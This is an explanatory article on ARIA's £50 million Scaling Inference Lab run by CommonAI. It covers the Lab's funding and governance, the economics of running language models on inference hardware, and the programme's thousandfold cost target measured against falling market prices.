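# The Scaling Inference Lab: ARIA and CommonAI's £50 million testbed for AI hardware

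## The February 2026 announcement and who is behind it

The Scaling Inference Lab is a British testbed for artificial intelligence (AI) hardware. It builds experimental racks, which are cabinets of servers with their own networking, power and cooling. Each rack includes one technology that nobody has yet proved in a complete system, such as a new kind of chip or a new way of connecting chips. The Lab then runs AI models on the rack and compares its performance with that of commercial equipment. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, pays for most of this work. CommonAI, a young engineering organisation with roots in Cambridge, carries it out.

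CommonAI (2026) announced on 26 February 2026 that ARIA had become a member and had given it an initial grant of £16 million out of a total commitment of £50 million. Organisations, including ARIA, take part in CommonAI's programmes by becoming members. ARIA leads and funds the Lab, while CommonAI sets it up and operates it inside working data centres. CommonAI gave no schedule or conditions for the remaining £34 million. The £50 million is about half the budget of Scaling Compute, the ARIA programme that includes the Lab and aims to make AI hardware more than a thousand times cheaper.

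### From a question to a chip and back

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. During training, developers feed the model vast amounts of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. The weights then stay fixed during inference.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot on their phone, "What can I cook with leeks and eggs?" The phone sends the question over the internet to a data centre, a building full of computers with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Software there splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A short word is often a single token, and a long one may be several. The software replaces each token with a number and sends the numbers to a server in one of the racks.

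The server contains accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the GPU, originally a graphics processor, which can do thousands of calculations at once. The accelerators hold the model's weights in memory and combine them with the numbers from the request, one layer of the model at a time. This produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, showing how likely it is to come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, then the accelerators repeat the process for the next token. In the simplest set-up, an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs through the model. The server turns the tokens back into words and sends them to the phone as they arrive, which is why a chatbot's answer usually appears a few words at a time.

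The largest models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, more than any single GPU now on sale has. Engineers split these models across several accelerators, which must exchange intermediate results for every token they produce. The same chips also serve many users at once. The speed and cost of the answer about leeks therefore depend on the memory, cables, switches and scheduling software as well as the accelerator, which is why the Lab tests whole racks.

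A developer pays for training up front. IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026) pointed out that inference costs grow with every user and question, and can become a permanent expense for a popular service. CommonAI described inference as the phase where most computing cost and energy use occurs, but gave no figures.

### ARIA and CommonAI

Programme directors, who serve fixed terms, lead much of ARIA's work. The director behind the Lab is Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer who came to ARIA from Sync Computing, a company he co-founded to help customers use cloud computing more efficiently. His term is nearing its end, according to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, and the agency has been advertising for a successor to run the Lab. The new director's duties include setting the Lab's operating model, long-term funding and governance. ARIA was still recruiting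 for the post in September 2026, more than six months after the announcement, so the Lab started work before its long-term funding was settled.

CommonAI was five months old when ARIA joined. Anthemis, which invests in young companies, launched it on 16 September 2025 with Cambridge AI Venture Partners, a team made up of Sir Andy Hopper, Gavin Ferris, Rob Mullins and Mike Halsall (Anthemis, 2025). Hopper chairs the board of the not-for-profit company at CommonAI's centre, and Ferris is its chief executive. Mullins, who helped design the Raspberry Pi, a cheap, credit-card-sized computer, is chief technology officer, according to *Raspberry Pi creator launches AI organisation to fuel scientific breakthroughs* (St John's College, Cambridge).

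There are two companies under the CommonAI name. CommonAI CIC employs the engineering effort and runs the Lab. CommonAI Compute Ltd arranges affordable access to GPUs for members. The letters CIC stand for community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. Hopper's Cambridge web page carries an argument for using such companies in industrial policy, *Industrial Strategy for the UK*: they can deliver engineering work much as ordinary companies do, but they have no shareholders, so nobody can buy them and they stay in the UK. (The law does also allow community interest companies with shares, so the protection depends on how the founders set up each one.)

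Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that helped to design this structure, calls the CIC a "club". Its *CommonAI* (2026) explains that the club divides its work into programmes and that members join the ones that match their interests. Members solve engineering problems together and can then use the results in their own products. Mullins describes small companies and academics as working together "like one big company".

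The results go into a shared collection, the Digital Commons, which will hold models, training data, software and hardware designs. Members get them first, and an embargo delays access for everyone else. Accounts differ on how much will be released afterwards. St John's College reported that CommonAI would share its outputs under a licence letting anyone use and modify them for free, while Mishcon de Reya mentions only "some open-sourcing after a given time period". The difference matters for the Lab because non-member startups would want to see its rack designs and the software that runs on the racks.

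The Lab was the first programme to start. The second, High Assurance, covers AI for uses where mistakes have serious consequences, such as banking. Barclays joined it when it invested in CommonAI in June 2026. The consultancy Intralink is recruiting members for CommonAI in Japan, according to its *CommonAI appoints us to expand AI ecosystem into Japan*, so the membership may become less British than the talk of national infrastructure around the Lab suggests.

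Ferris described the CIC at its launch as "unconflicted". That claim deserves some scrutiny because Anthemis intends to raise a series of venture funds under the CommonAI name, and its founder and chief executive, Amy Nauiokas, is also a CommonAI director, according to Retail Banker International's *Barclays invests in CommonAI*. The first planned fund would back companies that apply AI in heavily regulated industries. This is a different market from chip startups, so the overlap with the Lab looks small for now. The overlap would grow if a later fund invested in a company whose hardware was a candidate for the Lab, because CommonAI CIC runs the selection of the Lab's partners.

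CommonAI has a short history, so ARIA's case for choosing it rests on its people's earlier work on OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip that helps a computer check that its software is genuine. Another Cambridge community interest company, lowRISC, brought OpenTitan to market, and ARIA notes that Google and others now deploy it. Mishcon de Reya, which worked on both ventures, calls the resulting chip the first commercial one developed in the open and reports that it ships in Chromebook laptops. This is good evidence that a Cambridge non-profit can get separate companies to share engineering work and finish a product, but weaker evidence that CommonAI can run the Lab. A security chip is a small component with modest computing demands, whereas the Lab has to keep racks of unfamiliar hardware running and compare that hardware fairly with the best on the market.

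### Why hardware startups lack a place to show their work

ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* says that large, closed systems dominate the market for AI hardware, and that startups and research groups have no open platform on which to demonstrate what they have made. The maker of a closed system designs the chips, the links between them and much of the software to work together, and controls how the parts connect. Nvidia, the American company that leads the GPU market, sells complete racks of this kind. A startup with a better switch or memory chip cannot simply slot it into one of them. It would have to assemble the rest of the rack itself before a customer could run a model on it, and few young companies can afford to do that.

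A laboratory demonstration does not solve this problem. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) explains that a component's gain may vanish or grow once the component is part of a full system. For example, suppose a rack spends half its time calculating and half moving data, with no overlap. A new chip that calculates ten times as fast cuts the calculating time from 50 units to 5 but leaves the other 50 unchanged. The job now takes 55 units instead of 100, so the rack is only about 1.8 times as fast, although a buyer relying on a laboratory test of the chip alone might have expected a tenfold improvement.

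The Lab addresses this by supplying the rest of the system. Each rack, which ARIA calls a "structured pilot", contains one unproven technology. Outside users can run models on the rack, and the Lab can compare the whole rack with commercial products. Testing one new technology at a time also makes it easier to trace a good or bad result to its cause.

The timing may be favourable. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, describes the world's computing power as highly concentrated, but argues that training, inference and AI in physical devices increasingly call for specialised designs, which leaves room for newcomers. However, closed systems came to dominate partly because a company that designs every part together can tune the parts to each other, and its customers have one supplier to call when something breaks. An open rack has to make up for lacking both advantages.

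Bramhavar argues that most of the industry pursues the highest possible performance by integrating proprietary and largely uniform systems ever more tightly. He thinks costs would fall much faster with low-power chips, new kinds of networking and software, open interfaces, and quick rounds of building and testing. He presents this as a belief, and the Lab exists partly to test it.

The case for low-power chips has some basis in physics. The energy that a conventional chip uses to switch its circuits rises roughly with the square of the voltage, and high speeds need high voltages. A chip running at 80 per cent of the voltage uses about 64 per cent of the energy for each operation. It also runs more slowly, so a rack needs more chips to do the same work. More data then passes between chips, which calls for the new networking and for software to divide up the work. Open interfaces are published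 rules for how parts connect, so a startup can build to them without asking a competitor's permission. The argument is weakest on cost. If the extra chips, links and software cost more than the low-power chips save, tightly integrated systems remain the better choice.

Several people in the hardware business support the plan. Ralph Wittig, head of research at the chipmaker AMD, praises open testbeds. Wei-Han Lien, chief architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, says his company is working with ARIA on an open rack design that would combine parts from different suppliers. Both companies compete with Nvidia and would gain if customers could mix components, so their support shows commercial interest in open racks but does little to establish that such racks will be cheaper.

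By November 2026 the Lab had four numbered experimental systems, which it calls clusters, each with a partner. Cluster 1, with Quettaflop AI, is meant to get useful performance out of older, cheaper GPUs. Cluster 2, with Callosum, divides work among different kinds of chip. Cluster 3, with Oriole Networks, uses light to switch data between chips, and Cluster 4, with Lumai, uses light to do the calculations. Cluster 1 fits Bramhavar's argument least well, because older GPUs save more on the purchase price than on power. An earlier version of ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab*, online in June 2026, also named Sequrity.AI as a partner that would tune the software of the first clusters and help compare those clusters with the best commercial systems.

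### Timeline

- 16 September 2025: Anthemis and Cambridge AI Venture Partners launch CommonAI.
- 26 February 2026: ARIA joins CommonAI, which announces the Lab and the initial £16 million grant.
- 8 June 2026: In the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, ministers promise at least £20 million more to expand the Lab.
- 9 June 2026: Barclays invests an undisclosed sum in CommonAI, by the date in the database of Tech.eu (2026).
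- 10 September 2026: ARIA describes the first three clusters.
- 21 October 2026: The data-centre operator Kao Data (2026) announces that CommonAI has chosen it to host the Lab.
- Early November 2026: Trade press carries the plan to deploy Lumai's technology, in Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*.
- 6 December 2026: Ministers announce contracts worth £146.8 million for the chip companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, with details in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).
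- 8 December 2026: The government raises its extra money for the Lab to £25 million and states, in the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), that the Lab is already running real workloads on British hardware, without giving any measurements.

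## What it costs to run a trained model

The chatbot produces its answer about leeks and eggs in two phases, which strain different parts of the hardware. In the first phase, prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once. The prompt is usually much longer than the question on the user's screen, because software adds hidden instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. The average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

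In every layer of the model, a step called attention relates each token to the ones before it. This requires the accelerator to compute two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the key is used to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information passed on to them. A token's keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. By the end of prefill, the cache covers the whole prompt, and the model has produced the first token of its answer.

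The second phase, decode, writes the rest of the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, whereas prefill processes many tokens of the prompt at once. At each step the accelerator runs only the newest token through the model, reads the stored keys and values of all the earlier tokens, and adds the new token's keys and values to the cache. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token.

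### Operations per byte

An accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) compares this number with what it calls the chip's machine balance, which is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second). When a task's arithmetic intensity is below the machine balance, the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data, and when it is above, the speed of those units limits the task.

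Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers. Its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Rounding the bandwidth up to 3.5 terabytes a second gives a machine balance of about 570 operations per byte.

Each weight takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. During decode for a single user, the GPU performs only these two operations for each one-byte weight it reads. This arithmetic intensity of 2 operations per byte uses less than 0.5 per cent of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. During prefill of an 8,000-token prompt, the GPU can apply each weight to all 8,000 tokens, which gives 16,000 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decode, while arithmetic capacity usually limits prefill.

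A ten-token prompt with nothing added to it would leave the arithmetic units mostly idle even in prefill. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that models which use only some of their weights for each token are also pushing prefill towards the memory limit. But in Qwen3, one such family, decode still needed roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

Faster arithmetic alone does little for decode, but for years arithmetic improved most. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 (for high-precision, 64-bit numbers), while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. However, more recent estimates from Epoch AI show bandwidth growing faster than arithmetic across the world's stock of AI chips, at 4.1-fold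 a year compared with 3.4-fold. If that continues, the commercial racks that the Lab measures itself against will improve fastest in memory bandwidth, where startups see an opening.

### From one user to 64

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each. It takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits in the H100's 80. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for the time that one decode step takes when the text is short:

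time per step = the longer of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × number of users ÷ operations per second)

For one user, the first term is much longer than the second. Reading 70 gigabytes at 3.5 terabytes a second takes 20 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour. If the GPU costs £2 an hour, a million tokens cost about £11.

Operators reduce this cost by batching, in which the GPU reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of many users' answers. With 64 users the arithmetic intensity rises to 128, well below 570, so in principle each step still takes 20 milliseconds. The GPU would produce 3,200 tokens a second, and a million tokens would cost about £0.17. The two terms of Erdil's formula become equal at about 285 users. Beyond that, adding users slows every user's answer without making tokens cheaper.

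Memory runs out long before then. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 164 kilobytes of keys and values per token, at one byte per number, so an 8,000-token conversation needs 1.3 gigabytes. The weights leave only 10 gigabytes free, enough for seven such users. The GPU must also read every user's cache at every step, which slows each of the seven to about 44 tokens a second. Tokens then cost about £1.80 per million, ten times the ideal figure. A GPU with the same price and bandwidth but room for all 64 users would read 84 gigabytes of cache per step on top of the 70 gigabytes of weights, and its tokens would cost about £0.38 per million.

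*LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) describes how larger batches raise arithmetic intensity but enlarge the KV cache, and how grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several parts of the attention step share keys and values. Llama 3 already uses this method. Without it, the cache in the example would be eight times as large.

The £0.17 figure also excludes prefill. An 8,000-token prompt needs about 1,120 trillion operations, or at least 0.56 seconds of the GPU's time. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and the GPU does nothing else during prefill, this adds about £0.31 per million output tokens. Operators can avoid part of this cost by splitting prompts into pieces and processing them while the GPU decodes other users' answers, which leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle.

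A provider that promises quick replies has to run smaller batches, which raises the cost per token. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five simultaneous requests, the hardware produced 804 tokens a second in total and 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 in total but only 32 for each user. Nine in ten requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds under the light load, and within 9.2 seconds under the heavy one.

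Demand is also uneven. The GPU still costs £2 an hour at four in the morning, when few people are using the model. If the GPU produces only 40 per cent of the tokens it could over a day, each token costs two and a half times as much.

Real hardware does not reach its advertised speeds either. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs and found that GPUs achieved about 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth. At 30 per cent, the single user in the example would get 15 tokens a second instead of 50. That figure is probably too low for a single GPU, because the estimate includes time that chips spend exchanging data. Speculative decoding speeds up generation. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Epoch AI estimates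 that this increases overall throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### The cost formula

All of these effects fit into one formula:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × (capital + power + cooling + operations, per hour) ÷ tokens actually served per hour

| Part of the formula | What it depends on | New hardware that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Purchase price and years of use | Older GPUs (Cluster 1); cheaper memory |
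| Power | Energy per operation and per byte moved; electricity price | Low-voltage chips; calculation with light (Cluster 4); memory stacked on processors |
| Cooling | Heat from each rack; cooling method; climate | Any component that gives off less heat |
| Operations | Staff, repairs, floor space, software upkeep | Standard parts that engineers can swap |
| Tokens served per hour | Memory size and bandwidth, arithmetic speed, network delay, batch size, demand | Mixed chips (Cluster 2); optical switching (Cluster 3); calculation with light (Cluster 4) |

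A technology usually changes several terms at once, and may make some of them worse. Older GPUs save capital but tend to use more energy per token. Calculating with light adds arithmetic capacity, which is scarce in prefill but plentiful in decode, so its value depends on how much of the work is prefill. High-bandwidth flash, one of the technologies Ma and Patterson recommend, would hold about ten times as much data as today's fast memory at similar bandwidth. However, flash is slow to start each read and wears out with repeated writing. It would suit the weights, which stay fixed, but not the KV cache, which changes with every token.

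Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a rack costs £3 million, lasts five years and draws 100 kilowatts at 20p per kilowatt-hour. The rack then costs £68 an hour and its power £20. Adding £5 for cooling and £12 for operations brings the total to £105 an hour. Halving the power and cooling would cut the cost per token by 12 per cent, and even free electricity and cooling would cut it by only 24 per cent. Serving twice as many tokens at the same hourly cost would halve the cost per token. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* also identifies computing equipment as by far the largest expense in an AI data centre, and says that Nvidia's 72-GPU racks draw over 100 kilowatts each. Saving electricity therefore cannot bring low-power hardware anywhere near ARIA's thousandfold target. The hardware would have to cost much less to buy for each token it serves.

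The number of tokens served is also the hardest term to estimate. Epoch AI calculates that one of these racks could produce 400,000 output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, when requests have 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At £105 an hour, that would be about 7p per million tokens. Moonshot charges $4 per million, which Epoch AI guesses is close to its cost. If that guess is right, Moonshot has very large costs besides the hardware, or its servers produce far fewer tokens than Epoch AI calculated. This is a good reason for the Lab to measure throughput on real workloads.

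A token is also an imperfect unit of value. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that token prices kept falling while the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens per task.

### Larger models, longer texts and agents

The 70-billion-weight model in the example is dense, meaning it uses every weight for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model picks a few for each token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but the rack still has to hold all trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte each.

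Batching also works less well on these models. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so with more than about 100 users the rack reads nearly all the weights at every step but uses each weight for only about 3 per cent of the users. An operator needs about 31 times as many users to reach the same arithmetic intensity as with a dense model of the same size. Few services can fill batches that large without making users wait.

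The experts are spread over many chips, so tokens have to travel to the right chips and back in every layer. Ma and Patterson point out that these messages are small and frequent, so the delay on each one matters more than the bandwidth of the links. Dense models have a similar problem when engineers split them across chips for speed. Erdil extends the formula to several GPUs. Each GPU reads a smaller share of the weights, but the GPUs must combine their results several times per layer, which takes longer as more are added. For the 70-billion-weight model, with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a microsecond per hop between chips, speed peaks at about 16 GPUs. One user would then get about 315 tokens a second, and the GPUs would spend more than half their time communicating. With 64 GPUs, the speed would drop to about 210 tokens a second. At that point, only a faster network or fewer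 exchanges could speed up the answer.

Longer texts require more memory and more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's recent GPUs could together produce 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. It is less clear whether memory or arithmetic runs out first. Ma and Patterson list memory size and bandwidth as the main limits. In Epoch AI's calculation, though, lengthening prompts from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens cuts the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit from about 870 users per rack to 130. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the text grows, and Kimi compresses its KV cache, which saves memory but adds arithmetic. Epoch AI still describes very long requests, such as those in software engineering, as more deeply limited by memory. The Lab's findings about the same hardware could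 therefore vary with the models and prompt lengths it tests.

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, which adds decode steps and enlarges the cache. Agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps, pause while they wait for a tool to finish or a person to reply. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes how coding agents load a server: sessions run for many turns, each turn carries the whole history so far, and some sessions split into parallel sub-sessions.

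The server can then keep, delete or move the session's KV cache. In the 70-billion-weight example, the cache for a 25,000-token session, about average for coding agents, takes up 4.1 gigabytes. Keeping it in the GPU's memory takes space from other users. Deleting it means repeating at least 1.75 seconds of prefill when the agent resumes. Moving it to cheaper memory avoids both problems but needs fast links and good scheduling software. The next turn also has to reach a machine that can access the cache, or the prefill must be repeated anyway.

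The CPU, the general-purpose processor in a server, also matters more for agents because it runs tools such as web searches and program tests. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a test suite funded by ARIA, therefore records time spent waiting for tools separately from time spent running the model.

Commercial hardware is already adapting to this kind of work. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

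### Does inference take most of the computing?

The best public figures for 2025 do not support CommonAI's statement that inference accounts for most computing cost and energy use, at least for companies that develop leading models. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 the larger share went to R&D. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 40 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. The figures in Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* imply that inference had a lower share at two Chinese developers, about a fifth at MiniMax and a twentieth at Z.ai.

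CommonAI's statement is more plausible if it compares inference only with the final training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI found that those runs account for a small part of R&D computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes on experiments. Some R&D also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, and generating them takes the same prefill and decode as serving a customer. Cheaper inference hardware would reduce that cost too.

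Inference's share of AI computing worldwide could be higher than the developers' accounts suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Many of the other users run models that someone else trained, and they may well use most of their computing for inference. The evidence on energy is thinner because these figures measure spending or chip use, not electricity. An even split of OpenAI's computing suggests a roughly even split of its electricity use, but only if both kinds of work keep the chips equally busy.

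The balance may also have changed during 2026. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, but Sacra, which researches private technology companies, notes that this includes spending beyond serving customers, so the total does not show how much went to inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how AI companies allocate their computing power. If other developers published them too, outsiders could check CommonAI's claim, at least for frontier companies.

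## The thousandfold cost target and the falling prices it must beat

The Lab grew out of Scaling Compute, a research programme that ARIA opened to applicants in March 2024. ARIA wanted to cut the hardware cost of large-scale AI more than a thousandfold, without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories. It first set aside £42 million, as The Next Web's *UK looks to nature to train AI at 0.1% of the cost* (2024) reported. By October 2024, ARIA had picked 12 projects and the budget was nearly £50 million. The Lab's £50 million brought the programme's budget to nearly £100 million.

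### The argument from nature

Bramhavar first published his reasoning in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (November 2023). Computing became cheaper for more than fifty years as manufacturers improved their chips, but he argued that the usual methods no longer bring worthwhile gains. He took natural systems, which process complex information far more efficiently than computers do, as proof that much better hardware is possible. Natural systems store and process information in the same place, tolerate noise, and do not work in steps set by a clock.

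His simplest example is addition. An ordinary chip adds two numbers by switching many transistors between 0 and 1. If two wires carry currents that represent the numbers, joining the wires produces a current equal to the sum. A resistor can multiply, because the current through it depends on both the voltage and the resistance. A grid of resistors can therefore multiply a list of numbers by a matrix (a table of numbers), the main calculation in an AI model. Bramhavar cited designs with projected efficiency gains of more than a thousandfold. Such circuits are imprecise, but he noted that AI models often work well with low-precision numbers.

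This argument supports a large saving in energy better than one in money, because a brain's efficiency has no bearing on the price of making a chip, and equipment costs far more than electricity in an AI data centre. The programme's other aim, avoiding the most advanced factories, is a more direct way to make hardware cheaper. Bramhavar also accepted that moving data takes time and energy, so a circuit that only makes multiplication more efficient would not be enough.

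### The 12 projects

ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) sorted the projects into three groups.

| Group | Team | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | Imec | Estimate the efficiency and cost of systems that mix chips, memory and links of different kinds |
| Simulators | Imperial College London, Edinburgh and Cambridge | Predict how well future systems would train leading models |
| Networking | University of Oxford | Fit hundreds of connected accelerators on one computer card |
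| Networking | Alphawave Semi | Connect tens of thousands of accelerators up to 150 metres apart |
| New ways of computing | Fractile | Multiply matrices inside memory, using analogue circuits |
| New ways of computing | King's College London | Make training cheaper with brain-inspired circuits and learning methods |
| New ways of computing | Cornell University | Train models on low-precision hardware |
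| New ways of computing | Normal Computing | Invert matrices with connected oscillators |
| New ways of computing | Signaloid | Invert matrices approximately with a digital chip that handles probabilities |
| New ways of computing | Rain AI (two projects) | Speed up matrix inversion; train analogue networks that settle into low-energy states |
| New ways of computing | KU Leuven | Search for the best of a vast number of combinations with partly analogue circuits |

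Inverting a matrix means finding another matrix that undoes its effect. Some training methods use inversion to choose better adjustments to a model's weights, but inversion takes so much computing on today's hardware that developers mostly avoid these methods. ARIA asked for circuits that could invert a matrix to within 1 per cent, in a tenth of the time and with a thousandth of the energy of the best alternative.

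ARIA required teams to build working parts and then show by analysis that a full system made from them could reach the target of a thousandth of the cost. The programme could therefore meet its formal goal without anyone building a complete machine, which explains why it funds simulators and why a physical testbed was a useful addition.

Normal Computing has the clearest public result so far. Conventional chips spend energy suppressing random electrical noise, whereas Normal's CN101 chip uses the noise in its calculations. According to ARIA's *March update*, the team produced the chip in June 2025 and got data from its first test that August. ARIA called this "only an early signal" and said it was unclear whether the approach would work at larger sizes or on other models. Fortune (2026) also called the prototype an early step. The thousandfold gain in energy efficiency associated with CN101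 is a target for later chips. Normal still raised $50 million in a round led by Samsung's venture fund.

Signaloid has sent its C0-ASIC chip design for manufacture, and the first customer was due to receive samples in the third quarter of 2026, AI Spectrum India reported. The company claims that its technique often uses a thousandth of the energy of ordinary processors. That applies only to problems that ordinary processors solve through many randomised repetitions, and serving a chatbot is not one of them.

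Fractile is developing hardware for inference. It received £5 million, according to Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024). ARIA said it was an open question whether Fractile's analogue circuits could be precise enough for large-scale training. None of these projects has yet published measurements showing a fall in the cost of training or running a large model.

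### What should become a thousand times cheaper

The 2023 document promised hardware at a thousandth of the cost of "today's platforms", and one of its diagrams showed the goal as a cheaper training chip. The March 2024 call for proposals was more exact. ARIA wanted to cut the hardware cost of training three models to a fixed level of quality. The models came from MLPerf, a widely used set of AI tests. The call's charts plotted cost against training time, because a cheap system that takes years to train a model is of little use.

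In ARIA's one worked example, a system of 512 H100 GPUs completed a test based on the language model GPT-3 in 58.3 minutes. ARIA put the capital and operating cost at £4.4 million, which a thousandfold cut would reduce to £4,400. At £2 per GPU per hour, the run itself would cost only about £1,000, so almost all of the £4.4 million must be the cost of the machines.

The £4.4 million comes to about £8,600 per GPU, a little over a third of Epoch AI's 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100. ARIA may have used a figure closer to the manufacturing cost, since it asked its teams to estimate manufacturing costs too. It also left out switches, optical cables and cooling, and acknowledged that the true cost was higher. A startup's cost advantage would look much larger if it compared its own manufacturing cost with Nvidia's selling price.

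The University of Oxford's *New, ARIA-backed project aims to unlock radically cheaper AI hardware* described the goal in January 2025 as a thousandfold cut in the hardware cost of training. ARIA's website still used that wording in August 2026. In September, however, ARIA wrote that its 2024 target was to cut the cost of "running large-scale AI" by more than 1,000 times, which is not what the 2024 call asked for. Since 2024 ARIA has also used a broader phrase, the "cost of AI hardware", which could refer to training or running AI. That phrase was still on its programme page in November 2026.

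In *Moving Targets in AI* (2025), Bramhavar explained that he had chosen training partly because companies were already concentrating so heavily on inference. There was good reason to take inference more seriously after OpenAI released models that improve their answers by reasoning at length, which made inference another way to make AI more capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed how quickly training methods were changing. Bramhavar wrote that the programme had failed to foresee that training would take three forms, each with different demands on hardware: pre-training on large amounts of data, fine-tuning and repeated inference.

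The training and inference targets aren't interchangeable, because training processes many tokens together and needs a lot of arithmetic, while decode for a few users is limited mostly by memory access. A chip that made training a thousand times cheaper might do little to cut the cost of running a chatbot. The shift to inference also weakens ARIA's original claim to be funding a neglected area, because inference hardware attracts plenty of commercial money. The case for the Lab therefore has to rest on the shortage of places to test whole systems.

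### Prices are falling without the programme

The price customers pay for a fixed level of model ability, such as a given score on a software engineering test, is falling fastest. In a 2026 talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the speaker put the fall at 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months. Even the slow end of that range, tenfold in 18 months, is about 4.6-fold a year.

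Most of that fall does not come from better chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) isolates the effect of better algorithms by looking only at open models, which many companies compete to offer, and removing the fall in hardware prices. It finds that better algorithms bring an improvement of about threefold a year. Customers do not necessarily spend less, because agents can take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task, as the Conffab talk also noted.

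Hardware improves much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then rose quickly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which can mislead. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* found that, in one test with coding agents, Nvidia's B300 cost 47 per cent more than the older B200 for the same work at July 2026 prices. Software may account for some of the difference, which may narrow as engineers tune programs for the newer chip.

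Sellers' margins also affect prices. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI used what Google pays its manufacturing partners and what Nvidia charges its customers, so part of the gap is Nvidia's profit. Tougher competition could turn that profit into savings for buyers without any new technology, but only once. Nvidia could also cut its prices if a startup threatened its sales, so a newcomer ultimately has to beat Nvidia's costs as well as its current prices.

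The number of years needed for a thousandfold improvement at a steady rate is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor.

| Yearly improvement | Years to reach a thousandfold | Comparable trend |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.0 | Price of a fixed level of ability, when falling quickly |
| Threefold | 6.3 | Better algorithms alone |
| 49 per cent | 17.3 | AI chip performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 |
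| 40 per cent | 20.5 | A slightly slower hardware trend |

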